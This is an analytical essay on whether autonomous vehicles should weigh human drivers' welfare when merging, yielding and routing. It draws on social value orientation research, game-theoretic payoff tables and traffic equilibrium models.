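# Should autonomous vehicles act altruistically when human drivers cannot signal their social preferences?

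## The question and the terms it needs

The question is whether autonomous vehicles (AVs), which drive themselves without a human controlling them at that moment, should give weight to the welfare of the human drivers around them when those drivers have no reliable way to show how considerate they are. Highway merging is a standard test case. A car comes down a ramp in a lane that is about to end. On the main road is a line of AVs and human-driven vehicles (HVs), all moving at a speed that suits them. Somebody in the line has to make room and lose a little time, but nobody in the line or on the ramp knows who it will be.

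*Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) studies this scene. If the AVs in the line consider only their own progress, the merge depends on the human drivers. The ramp car then gets stuck, or its driver waits for an HV and cuts in front of it without knowing whether it will slow down. In the paper's alternative, one AV slows and holds back the vehicles behind it, which may not be able to see the ramp, while the AVs ahead speed up to open a gap. An *altruistic AV* is one whose objective gives positive weight to the welfare of other road users.

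*Mixed traffic* is traffic in which AVs and HVs share the road. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares how people deal with AVs and with software agents, predicts that mixed traffic will become more common and leaves open whether AVs will ever replace ordinary cars entirely. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) also treats mixed traffic as the near-term condition of road networks. The merge would be much easier if all the vehicles were AVs, because they could coordinate by vehicle-to-vehicle communication (V2V), a radio link over which equipped vehicles share data such as position and speed. V2V can also carry camera and lidar (laser ranging) data, which lets one AV use another's view to see past an obstacle. In the 2021 work, AVs do not share their plans over V2V, so each one decides for itself without knowing what the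 others are about to do.

### Social value orientation

A *social preference* is how much a person cares about outcomes for others relative to their own. Psychologists express it as an angle, the *social value orientation* (SVO): 0 degrees is purely selfish, 45 degrees weighs self and others equally, and 90 degrees is purely altruistic. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving*, took the angle over for vehicles and wrote a vehicle's total utility as

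total utility = own reward × cos(φ) + others' reward × sin(φ)

where φ is the SVO angle and the others' reward is whatever the vehicle can estimate of it from its own position.

Suppose an AV on the main road has three options as the ramp car approaches. The rewards below are invented, but the calculation follows the formula.

| Option | Own reward | Others' reward | Total at 0° | Total at 45° | Total at 90° |
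|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 10 | 2 | 10.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Ease off and open a gap | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 10.6 | 8.0 |
| Brake hard | 1 | 9 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 |

The selfish AV holds its speed, the 45-degree AV eases off, and the purely altruistic AV brakes hard because its own loss has no weight at 90 degrees. Braking hard gives the lowest combined reward, 10, compared with 12 for holding speed and 15 for easing off. Toghi and colleagues also found in their simulations that the best angle was somewhere between the extremes. The AV switches from holding speed to easing off where tan(φ) = 3/6, at about 27 degrees.

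"Others' reward" can be defined in more than one way. If it is a plain sum over the other vehicles, then at 45 degrees each of them counts as much as the AV itself, and an AV with nine neighbours gives its own reward a tenth of the total weight. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* instead gives an HV less weight the farther away it is.

Researchers still use the formula. *Learn2Drive* (2025) puts an SVO parameter into the controller of a single AV and lets it vary with traffic conditions. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026), a study of congestion at bottlenecks, applies the same sine and cosine weights to human drivers but uses delay instead of reward. Its condition on the angle allows values from roughly −27 to 153 degrees. That range includes negative angles, which describe people who will accept a loss to make others worse off, and angles above 90 degrees, which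 describe people who count their own gain as a loss.

Toghi and colleagues also divided an AV's altruism according to who benefits. *Sympathy* is altruism toward human drivers. *Cooperation among AVs* is the altruism of AVs toward one another. (Said of a human driver who lets someone in, "cooperation" has only its ordinary sense.) A second angle θ sets the mix:

others' reward = AVs' reward × sin(θ) + HVs' reward × cos(θ)

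At θ = 90 degrees only fellow AVs count, and at 0 degrees only humans. Where both counted, Toghi and colleagues chose 45 degrees because both kinds of vehicle carry people or goods and neither deserves priority. They treated the two groups separately because humans may not return sympathy, whereas AVs that run the same policy can rely on one another. The second reason assumes that AVs share a policy, which depends on the industry as much as on traffic. In a follow-up, *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) note that AVs on real roads may come from different manufacturers and follow different policies.

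### How widely human preferences vary

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, introduced a questionnaire that many researchers now use to find a person's angle. It has six items. In each, the respondent picks a point on a line of possible splits between themselves and a stranger; on one line, for instance, the respondent keeps x, anywhere from 50 to 100, and the stranger gets 150 − x. The angle is

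SVO = arctan[(mean given to the other − 50) / (mean kept − 50)]

and runs from about −16 degrees, for someone who always tries to stay ahead of the other, to about 61, for someone who always gives the other as much as possible. The ends of the scale are therefore not those of the textbook circle, and a perfect altruist scores 61 and not 90.

People's scores on this scale vary widely. Among the 56 people whom Murphy and colleagues tested with this questionnaire and two older ones, about 59 per cent were classed as prosocial and 35 per cent as individualistic, yet the most common score on the new questionnaire was 7.82 degrees, which corresponds to perfectly individualistic choices. de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, gave the questionnaire to 495 members of a representative Dutch panel once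 a month for six months. The mean was 28.4 degrees, with a standard deviation of 13.0 and a range from −16.1 to 61.4, and the scores clustered around 8 and 35. Samples also differ. *Future of nature, our future* classed 77 per cent of its Polish and 83 per cent of its Swedish respondents as prosocial, while the participants in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* averaged only 20.86 degrees. If we apply these averages directly to the invented merge above, which is a rough use of a questionnaire score, the average Dutch respondent would only just ease off, and the average participant at 20.86 degrees would not.

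In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic*, the third of the group's 2021 papers, Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021) assumed that every human driver is selfish. They call this a worst case, which is sensible to plan for, but it would be wrong as an estimate because most of these measurements found a majority of people to be prosocial. Still, it is not obvious how much that majority helps an AV. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people answer the questionnaire and then play a single anonymous prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player gains by defecting and both lose if both defect). The angle correlated with cooperation at only 0.239, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. Splitting money with a stranger is also a different decision from braking for another driver. Even an AV that knew the exact angle of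 the driver beside it would therefore know rather little about what that driver will do in the next four seconds.

### The claim that drivers cannot communicate their preferences

The case for putting the altruism in the AV rests on a short passage in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*. Toghi and colleagues write that AVs either have the same SVO or can obtain each other's over V2V, but that a human driver's utility and SVO are "subjective and inconstant" and therefore cannot reach the AVs. The passage conflates three claims: that the preference is private, that it changes, and that there is no channel for communicating it.

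The "therefore" does not follow, because something private and changeable can still be communicated. A driver's intention to turn left is private and lasts a few seconds, yet a turn signal communicates it well. Drivers cannot signal their SVO because present cars and conventions give them no channel for it, and that could be changed.

A driver's SVO is private in that no sensor reads it, but people disclose it readily on a six-item form, and their driving may reveal some of it. Several groups estimate it from a vehicle's motion, but Valiente and colleagues argue that this is almost impossible in real time when two vehicles meet only briefly, such as at an intersection. So the dispute is over how much an AV can learn about a driver's SVO in the time it has.

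The evidence goes against calling the trait itself "inconstant". In the Dutch panel, correlations between scores from different months ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and the intra-class correlation, which measures how consistently each person scores over time, was 0.78. About 12 per cent of respondents changed category from one month to the next. The money in that study was hypothetical, and de Matos Fernandes and colleagues cite a small student sample with real money in which the correlation over a week was only 0.35, so the question is not fully settled. The claim is much stronger when applied to behaviour. Toghi and colleagues point to fatigue, distraction and stress, any of which can make a considerate person drive inconsiderately. People also react to whom they are dealing with. *Reciprocity as an Individual Difference* (Ackermann, Fleiß and Murphy, 2013) studied how a person's social preferences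 shift with information about the other party's intentions or past behaviour. The other party may also be a machine, and *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) reviews experiments in which human drivers behaved differently around AVs, in one case only when they could see that the vehicle was an AV.

The remaining issue is the channel through which drivers could signal their preferences. *Relational Archetypes* notes that road users rely on explicit rules, such as turn signals, and implicit ones, such as body language. A turn signal indicates a manoeuvre, while a wave of the hand comes closer to expressing goodwill, if the AV can see it and read it correctly. V2V does not fill the gap by itself, as one of the 2021 papers incidentally shows. In *Altruistic Maneuver Planning*, Toghi and colleagues assume that all vehicles, including HVs, have V2V, but a human's willingness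 to cooperate remains unknown because the link shares observations of the road, not willingness. The 2022 restatement in *Robustness and Adaptability* drops the argument from inconstancy but still concludes that HVs cannot communicate SVO directly and "we should not expect HVs to cooperate".

The original passage lists two unknowns: how much a driver cares about others and what the driver wants. An altruistic AV does not need to know the first, because it does not rely on the human to concede anything, but it still has to assume something about the second, because its formula includes the other drivers' reward. In the 2021 papers that reward is mostly speed (the utility of an HV is "e.g., its speed"), with a bonus when the ramp car merges, and the evaluation counts crashes. The proposal thus assumes that human drivers want to go fast and arrive safely.

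Drivers usually want to keep their preferred speed, but they may also prefer to drop in behind a lorry, stay in an exit lane or have more space. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* describes a simulated merge in which two cars at their preferred speeds would miss each other by 0.2 metres. A simulated driver modelled only to keep its preferred speed would carry on. A human would probably widen the gap, and the model reproduces this only if it includes something besides speed. An AV that helps people toward a goal they do not have may count as altruistic by its own measure but still get in their way.

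### What "should" means here

The question whether an AV should make room has at least three senses, and evidence for one often does little for the others.

"Should" can mean that altruistic AVs would make traffic as a whole do better, with fewer crashes, fewer failed merges and more total distance travelled. Simulation and traffic theory can address this claim. But even a clear result in favour would not show that AVs need to be altruistic, because there may be other ways to get the same benefit. *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits* (2025) argues that AVs which learn to pursue their own interest can still behave in ways that benefit traffic as a whole.

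It can also mean that making room is fair to the people in the car. In the 2021 merge, when the AV slows down for a stranger on the ramp, its occupants lose time, and so do the people in the vehicles held up behind it. A better overall outcome does not give any of them that time back. The 45-degree mix of sympathy and cooperation treats human-driven and autonomous vehicles equally, but it does not settle whether passengers have agreed to ride in a car that gives way.

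Lastly, "should" can mean that law or morality requires altruism. A car may have a duty to yield even where yielding does the group more harm than good, and may have no such duty where yielding would do a lot of good. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the moral question comes up constantly in everyday driving, because every choice of speed and position moves risk from some road users to others. They also argue that a car cannot avoid the question by braking. In their representative German survey, respondents wanted AVs to do more than avoid collisions, and were willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of others.

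### Altruism and caution

A cautious car also brakes, however, and from the next lane this can look just like altruism. Suppose the AV in the invented merge is at 0 degrees, so it gives others no weight. A crash is worth −100 to it, and it estimates the probability that the ramp car will cut in and hit it as p. Holding speed is then worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, which falls below 7, the value of easing off, once p exceeds about 3 per cent. Above that level, the selfish AV opens the same gap as the altruistic one. If the ramp driver visibly slows down and p drops below it, the selfish AV closes the gap again, while the 45-degree AV still eases off because its rewards in the table don't depend on the risk of a crash.

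An AV can also be altruistic without being cautious. In the 2021 merge, some of the AVs help by accelerating, which a vehicle that was only cautious would be unlikely to do. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022), in *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, write that AVs often drive with extreme caution because they lack an understanding of human behaviour, and that this confuses the humans around them and creates bottlenecks. They similarly treat aggressiveness and caution in people as traits, but selfishness and altruism as preferences. An aggressive driver is therefore not necessarily selfish, even though aggressiveness and selfishness often go together.

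*Exploitation* means taking a selfish gain because one expects the other party to give way. Both over-cautious AVs and AVs designed to yield are vulnerable to it. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* describes how cooperative drivers' willingness to make room leaves them open to more aggressive drivers, and Valiente and colleagues describe the same danger for over-cautious AVs. The remedy depends on why the AV yields. Better prediction of human drivers would make an over-cautious AV yield less often, but an AV whose objective makes it yield would continue to do so.

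## Game theory of a single encounter: when a car can ignore what the other driver wants

An altruistic AV has to choose before it knows what the human beside it will do. How much that matters depends on what each stands to gain or lose, which game theory shows in a table of payoffs. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used the three games below to test whether people cooperate with machines as readily as with one another, and found that they mostly did not. Each game has a counterpart on the road. The first number in each pair is the AV's payoff and the second is the human's. To "defect" is to refuse to cooperate.

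| Game | Both cooperate | Only the AV cooperates | Only the human cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 70, 70 | 20, 100 | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 70, 70 | 0, 100 | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |
| Stag Hunt | 100, 100 | 0, 50 | 50, 0 | 50, 50 |

A merge is a game of *chicken*. Each vehicle can yield or go. Going is best if the other yields, but if both go, they crash. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) describes the game with two drivers approaching each other on a single-lane road, and finds the same structure at intersections and in lane changes.

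Two drivers in dense traffic can face a Prisoner's Dilemma when each chooses whether to stay in lane or weave to get ahead. A driver who weaves gains at the expense of one who stays, but both do worse if both weave than if both stay. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* cites simulations by Tanimoto and colleagues in which this dilemma arose at moderate traffic densities.

A *Stag Hunt* is an encounter in which cooperation works only if both sides join in. In a jam on a two-lane motorway, an ambulance can get through only if the car in the left lane pulls to the left edge and the car beside it pulls to the right. If both do, the road reopens sooner and both gain, but a car that pulls over alone gives up its place without letting the ambulance through.

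The games differ in *greed*, which is what a player gains by defecting against someone who cooperates, and *fear*, which is what a player saves by defecting against someone who defects. Chicken has greed (30) but no fear, because yielding to a car that goes is better than crashing. The Stag Hunt has fear (50) but no greed. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, at 30 each.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* used these definitions to classify 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company. About 4 per cent were a dilemma for the driver changing lanes and 11 per cent for the car behind. Most of these dilemmas were Stag Hunts or Prisoner's Dilemmas. Chicken made up 54 of the 848 dilemmas that the car behind faced, and 33 lane changes were a dilemma for both vehicles. This is weak evidence that Chicken is rare on the road, because the data contain only lane changes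 that went ahead and the study infers the payoffs from how people drove. The paper also describes its analysis as a demonstration of a method, since the dataset has known inaccuracies.

### When the AV should cooperate

Let p be the chance that the human cooperates and w the weight that the AV puts on the human's payoff, so that the AV's total is its own payoff plus w times the human's. (The weight w is the tangent of the SVO angle.) In Chicken the two options are worth

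yield: p(70 + 70w) + (1 − p)(20 + 100w)

go: p(100 + 20w)

and yielding is better when

p < (20 + 100w) / (50 + 50w).

A selfish AV, with w = 0, yields only if p is below 0.4. This limit rises with w and reaches 1 at w = 0.6, an angle of about 31 degrees. From there on, the AV yields whatever p is. If the AV goes and the human yields, the AV gains 30 and the human loses 50, and at w = 0.6 the human's weighted loss (0.6 × 50) cancels the AV's gain.

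In the Prisoner's Dilemma the options are worth

cooperate: p(70 + 70w) + (1 − p)(100w)

defect: 100p + (1 − p)(30 + 30w)

The AV gains 70w − 30 by cooperating, whether or not the human cooperates. Its choice therefore doesn't depend on p, and it should cooperate when w exceeds 3/7, which corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees.

In the Stag Hunt they are worth

cooperate: p(100 + 100w) + (1 − p)(50w)

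defect: 50p + (1 − p)(50 + 50w)

and the AV should cooperate only when

p > 1 / (2(1 + w)).

| SVO angle | w | Chicken: yield if p is below | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt: cooperate if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0.40 | defect | 0.50 |
| 15° | 0.27 | 0.74 | defect | 0.39 |
| 31° | 0.60 | always yield | cooperate | 0.31 |
| 45° | 1.00 | always yield | cooperate | 0.25 |
| 60° | 1.73 | always yield | cooperate | 0.18 |

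In the Stag Hunt, more altruism lowers the probability of the human pulling over at which the AV should pull over too, but never to zero. An AV that weights the human's payoff equally with its own should still stay in its place if that probability is less than one in four, because by pulling over alone it would lose 50 and the human would still get 50. Altruism can therefore replace knowledge of the human where the AV can help alone, as in Chicken, but not where success needs the human's help.

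Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, derive cut-offs for any game of this kind, and their results agree with the ones here. They express altruism as the share of total weight that a player gives to the other's payoff. With the payoffs above, a player cooperates whatever the other does once this share reaches 0.375 in Chicken (w = 0.6) and 0.3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma (w = 3/7). In the Stag Hunt the share must reach 1, which means the player would have to give its own payoff no weight.

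The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma holds only when greed and fear are equal, because otherwise p does not drop out. Suppose weaving is less harmful, so that two drivers who both weave get 50 each instead of 30. An AV with w = 0.6 should then stay in lane only if p is above 0.625. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies such cases with the same form of utility. When fear exceeds greed, each player's willingness to cooperate depends on expecting the other to cooperate, so the same people with the same payoffs can settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Hashidate also shows that a player who doubts their own estimate of the other may stop cooperating even when the estimate supports cooperation. For an AV, this kind of doubt has opposite effects in different encounters, since a pessimistic AV yields more in Chicken but stays where it is in the Stag Hunt.

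The cut-offs also depend on how the AV adds up welfare. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses the logarithms of the payoffs, which gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. Doing the same in Chicken would lower the weight at which the AV yields even to a human who yields from 0.6 to about 0.28, because going would leave that human with a payoff of only 20.

The payoff of 0 for a crash is a larger problem. It comes from an economics experiment in which a point was worth two US cents, and it is far too mild for a road. If each side loses 1,000 points in a crash, a selfish AV already yields unless it is more than 97 per cent sure that the human will. The cut-off of 0.6 stays the same, because it comes from the case in which the human yields and no crash can happen. With a realistic payoff for a crash, altruism therefore changes what the AV does only when the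 AV is almost certain that the human will yield.

Even where the AV yields whatever p is, the 100 in the table still assumes that the human wants to go first.

### When both cars give way

In the Chicken table, the total is highest, at 140, when both cars yield, so an equal-weight AV can always yield without harm. But real courtesy often wastes time. In the merge that Toghi and colleagues simulated, an AV might slow down to open a gap just as the ramp car brakes to slot in behind it, and both would lose speed needlessly.

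Shirado and colleagues use a version of Chicken that allows for this. Free passage is worth b, yielding costs c whether or not the other car also yields, and a crash is worth 0. For an AV with weight w on the human's payoff, the options are

yield: b − c + w(b − pc)

go: p[b + w(b − c)]

and yielding is better when

p < 1 − c / (b(1 + w)).

A selfish AV should go if the probability that the human will yield is above 1 − c/b. For an AV that weights the human equally with itself, the limit is 1 − c/(2b). With b = 100 and c = 20, these limits are 0.8 and 0.9. If the AV is 85 per cent sure that the human will yield, the selfish AV goes and the equal-weight AV yields. At 95 per cent, both should go. An equal-weight AV that yields at 95 per cent makes a mistake by its own standard, because yielding gives the pair an expected total of 161 and going gives 171.

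Unlike in the first Chicken game, no finite weight removes p from this condition. A human who has already slowed down gets b − c whatever the AV does, so yielding to that person does them no good. A more severe crash narrows the range in which going is right. If a crash is worth −1,000 to each side, the limits become 0.982 and 0.991, so the AV would need to see something as clear as the ramp car braking hard before going. But an altruistic AV that waits even then wastes its passengers' time without helping anyone.

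### When people learn that the car always yields

The analysis so far assumes a single encounter with p fixed. Over many encounters, p changes in response to what the AV does. Once people learn that the AV always yields, a selfish driver goes every time, because the driver gets 100 by going and only 70 by yielding. In the first Chicken game, the AV then gets 20 and the human 100, for a total of 120 instead of the 140 they would get if both yielded.

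A driver need not be very selfish to go first when a car is certain to yield. The cut-off of 0.6 applies to humans as well, so anyone whose angle is below about 31 degrees would do so. The average respondent in the Dutch panel, at 28.4 degrees, is just below this, assuming people give an AV and its passengers as much weight as they give a stranger. Salahshour and Couzin call such players "conditional defectors" because they yield to the selfish and take advantage of altruists. In their analysis of games like Chicken, only this type and unconditional cooperators remain. Their model assumes that players can see each other's altruism. Human drivers cannot signal theirs on the road, but the policy of a fleet of AVs can become common knowledge.

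The AV's objective may not count being exploited as a loss. If the AV weights both drivers' payoffs equally, being exploited scores lower than mutual courtesy (120 versus 140). But if its relative weight on the human's payoff, w, exceeds 5/3 (about 59 degrees), being exploited scores higher.

Whether exploitation harms traffic as a whole depends on the payoffs. In Shirado and colleagues' game, with b = 100 and c = 20, a car that always yields to a human who always goes produces a total of 180, while mutual yielding produces 160. Exploitation is efficient in this game, but the AV's passengers do worse than the human every time. Taking turns also produces 180 and gives each side 90 on average, so the objection to exploitation here is that it is unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploited AV gets 0 and the human gets 100, for a total of 100, compared with 140 for mutual cooperation and 60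 for mutual defection.

In the Stag Hunt, being predictable helps the AV. A selfish driver who knows that the AV will pull over gets 100 by pulling over too and only 50 by staying put. So a reputation for always cooperating can raise p in cases where altruism alone could not make up for a low p.

### Millard-Ball's model of pedestrians

Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises the best-known application of this argument, a model of pedestrians and AVs published in a planning journal in 2018. A pedestrian at a crossing without a signal weighs the time saved by crossing now against the risk of injury. Human drivers do not want to hit anyone, but a few are distracted or drunk, and the pedestrian has far more to lose. Pedestrians therefore usually wait, even where they have the right of way. An AV is never drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so the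 pedestrian can step out safely if the AV has enough distance to brake. UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* reports that, in the model, the pedestrian yields to a conventional car but crosses ahead of a self-driving one.

With the Chicken payoffs, where a crash is worth −1,000, even a small risk of a crash deters a selfish pedestrian. If q is the chance that the car does not stop, going is worth 100(1 − q) − 1,000q to the pedestrian and waiting is worth 70(1 − q) + 20q, so going is better only when q is below about 3 per cent. A small rate of drunk or inattentive driving therefore protects the priority of all drivers, even careful ones.

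Millard-Ball's conclusion holds only if people can recognise AVs. As The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* notes, he expects AVs to arrive gradually, and a pedestrian who cannot tell which cars are which may wait to be sure that a car has seen them. An unmarked AV therefore benefits from pedestrians' fear of human drivers. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that human drivers fail to stop 10 per cent of the time and AVs always stop. The average risk falls below 3 per cent only once about 71 per cent of cars are AVs, and stepping out then becomes worth the risk. Pedestrians could therefore start exploiting AVs quite suddenly as their share grows, or much earlier if the vehicles are easy to recognise.

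Based on the model, Millard-Ball expects AVs to be slow in dense city centres, where some trips would shift to walking and cycling. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* adds that this slowness may hold back AV adoption. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or give pedestrians more of the street. Millard-Ball also doubts that AVs will cooperate with one another, since each could cut in front of another, knowing that the other will brake.

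These AVs yield out of caution, not altruism, but the pedestrian's incentive is the same. A pedestrian who steps onto a marked crossing in front of an AV may not be doing anything wrong, only claiming a legal priority that they had been too afraid of human drivers to use. The case against exploitation is stronger when a driver cuts into a gap they have no right to.

There is some evidence that drivers take advantage of cautious AVs. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, with only 18 participants, in which drivers accepted smaller gaps around an AV. The researchers attributed this to drivers exploiting the AV's defensive driving. The paper also calls taking the gap a "dominant strategy" against an AV that always yields, which is slightly too strong. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other side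 does, but in Chicken, going is the driver's best choice only because the AV always yields. If the AV sometimes went, or remembered who had taken advantage of it, the driver's best choice could change.

### Reciprocity

A reciprocating AV yields until someone exploits it, then goes first the next time it meets that person. In the Chicken table, the exploiter gains 30 at the first meeting (100 instead of 70) but has to yield at the next and loses 50 (20 instead of 70). A selfish driver is therefore better off being courteous only if the chance that the AV will meet them again and recognise them is above 0.6.

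Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested reciprocity when the two cars were almost certain to meet again. Participants played 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and a virtual AV approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned up to 13 cents a round and lost a cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the AV always backed off if the human took the bridge. In the other group, it also backed off, but then blocked the bridge for about 18 seconds in the next round, which limited the human's pay to about two cents. The researchers computed this punishment as the best policy for the AV that kept the human's pay under that limit, so it was milder than blocking the bridge for good.

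About 15 per cent of participants in each group never took the AV's turn. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment, so reciprocity worked, though far from perfectly. Only 32 per cent of the control group called their own driving fair, so most of them seem to have known they were driving unfairly. Cooper and colleagues also had the AV sound its horn when a participant bullied it and when it retaliated, because without the horn people did not understand why it was blocking them. The experiment does not separate the effect of the horn from that of the punishment.

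On a public road, an AV usually has only a tiny chance of meeting the same driver again. A fleet could raise that chance by sharing records of number plates, but this would reduce drivers' privacy. Punishment also delays the AV's own passengers and anyone behind them. It conflicts with strong altruism too, because above w = 0.6, going first against a human who yields lowers the AV's total for that encounter. An AV with such a weight would punish only if its objective counted the effect on later encounters or if a separate rule required it.

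### Occasional firmness

An AV can be firm without remembering anyone by going with some small probability in every encounter, so that no driver can be sure it will yield. The threat has to be credible. If a crash has a payoff of −1,000, a 3 per cent chance that the AV will go is enough to deter a selfish driver. But the threat works only because the crash would be terrible, and for the same reason no manufacturer could defend carrying it out. With a milder penalty, the AV has to go more often, about 30 per cent of the time if the worst outcome is a fright with a payoff of −50.

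In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a firm AV with real pedestrians. Their model, *Sequential Chicken*, divides the approach into short turns. On each turn, both sides choose to move slowly or fast, and the model calculates the best probabilities for each by working backwards from the possible endings. The chance of yielding rises as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that neither has yielded. Twenty-seven pedestrians each crossed 20 times in front of a small vehicle that used this model.

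The pedestrians' behaviour fitted the model closely, and they yielded more as the vehicle came nearer. But the best fit implied that they would give up only three seconds to avoid the bad outcome, while the vehicle was set to give up 100. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an invasion of their personal space as well as a collision, which would mean that an AV can deter people without putting them in real danger. The set-up offers another explanation, since the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and carried a person who could stop it. In all three emergency stops, the pedestrian said they had been testing that person on purpose. Pedestrians won 57 per cent of the conflicts, but the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close, so this figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street. Because every pedestrian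 met the same firm vehicle, the experiment shows that people negotiate with such a vehicle, but not how much time it saves compared with one that always yields.

People may also get used to firmness. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested an autonomous car that tried to make human drivers slow down. This worked at first, but by the end online participants passed the car significantly more often, and people in a driving simulator had learned to anticipate and avoid its manoeuvres. An AV that only pretends to be firm would probably lose its effect similarly, at least on people who meet it often.

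## Traffic models: altruistic cars choosing routes and lanes

An altruistic AV makes room for one driver at a merge, but its choice of route through a road network changes the travel times of drivers it never meets. Those drivers may change their own routes in response. Traffic is in *selfish equilibrium* when no driver can shorten their own trip by switching routes. *Total delay*, in the models below, is the sum of all vehicles' travel times. The *marginal social cost* of a road is the increase in total delay when one more vehicle takes it, which equals that vehicle's own travel time plus the time it adds to everyone else's trip on that road.

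A selfish driver takes the route with the shortest travel time, while a fully altruistic AV takes the one with the lowest marginal social cost, which is its own travel time plus the delay it adds for other vehicles. Because the AV still counts its own time, "fully altruistic" here means a social value orientation of 45 degrees, with a plain sum over the other vehicles, rather than 90 degrees.

### Two roads

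Suppose a constant road always takes 1 hour, while a variable road takes x hours when a share x of traffic uses it. Selfish drivers all take the variable road, because it never takes longer than the constant one, so everyone's trip lasts 1 hour. The average time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when traffic splits evenly. Including the delay it causes others, each additional car adds 2x hours to total travel time on the variable road and 1 hour on the constant road. An altruistic AV therefore avoids the variable road whenever it carries more than half the traffic.

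Let a share a of traffic, up to one half, be altruistic AVs. They take the constant road and leave the variable road to the humans, so

average time = a + (1 − a)²

At a = 0.3, the average trip takes 0.79 hours. AV riders still take 1 hour and human drivers take 0.7 hours (42 minutes), so each human driver saves 18 minutes and nobody's trip is longer than at the start. But an AV rider who could switch the car to selfish routing would also arrive in about 42 minutes, so the gain lasts only if riders accept the difference or cannot change the setting.

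To do this, the AVs need to know how much traffic is on the variable road and how fast its travel time rises, but not anyone's SVO. If some humans were also altruistic and took the constant road, x would be lower and the AVs would adjust. More generally, *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) shows that if each user picks a single road, travel times rise linearly, and a share a of users is fully altruistic, total delay is at most (4 − 2a)/(3 − a) times the optimum. This limit falls from 4/3 with no altruists, which is where the two-road example starts, to 1 when everyone is altruistic.

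The proposal to use AVs in this way goes back to *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018), which models selfish human drivers alongside AV riders who accept a limited detour, for instance a trip 20 per cent longer than the fastest one in exchange for a cheaper ride. Roads in the model can jam, so beyond a certain density fewer vehicles get through and each takes longer. The paper simulates two residential roads, one 2.5 times as long as the other, with AVs making up half the traffic. The average trip took about 495 seconds in a badly jammed selfish equilibrium, 226 in the best selfish equilibrium and 114 when AV riders would accept trips up to 2.5 times as long as the fastest. Only the drop from 226 to 114 seconds comes from altruism, so the fourfold improvement in the paper's abstract overstates altruism's effect.

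A much smaller detour also helped. On four parallel roads where three quarters of the vehicles were AVs, total delay was 14 per cent lower than in the best selfish equilibrium when the AVs accepted trips up to 25 per cent longer, and 16 per cent lower when they accepted trips up to 50 per cent longer. Bıyık and colleagues calculate these equilibria but leave open how to move real traffic into them.

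### When human drivers take the space

Human drivers could not undo the AVs' help in the two-road example because they were all on the variable road already. Suppose the constant road takes 0.8 hours instead of 1. Selfish traffic then splits 80 per cent to the variable road and 20 per cent to the constant one, and every trip takes 0.8 hours. If a tenth of the traffic becomes altruistic AVs and moves to the constant road, humans switch from that road to the variable one until the variable road again carries 80 per cent, and nobody's travel time changes. The average falls only when AVs exceed 20 per cent of traffic, because then no humans remain on the constant road to switch.

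*When Altruism Meets Autonomy* finds the same pattern at a weaving ramp, a stretch of motorway where an off-ramp comes soon after an on-ramp. Vehicles going straight on in the outer lane can either stay there among the cars entering and leaving (*steadfast* vehicles) or move to the inner lane (*bypassing* vehicles). Each option gets slower as traffic in the lane and the amount of merging increase. The paper studies ramps where selfish drivers bypass too often because they ignore the delay they cause others. A central controller decides how many AVs stay in the outer lane, allowing for how human drivers will respond.

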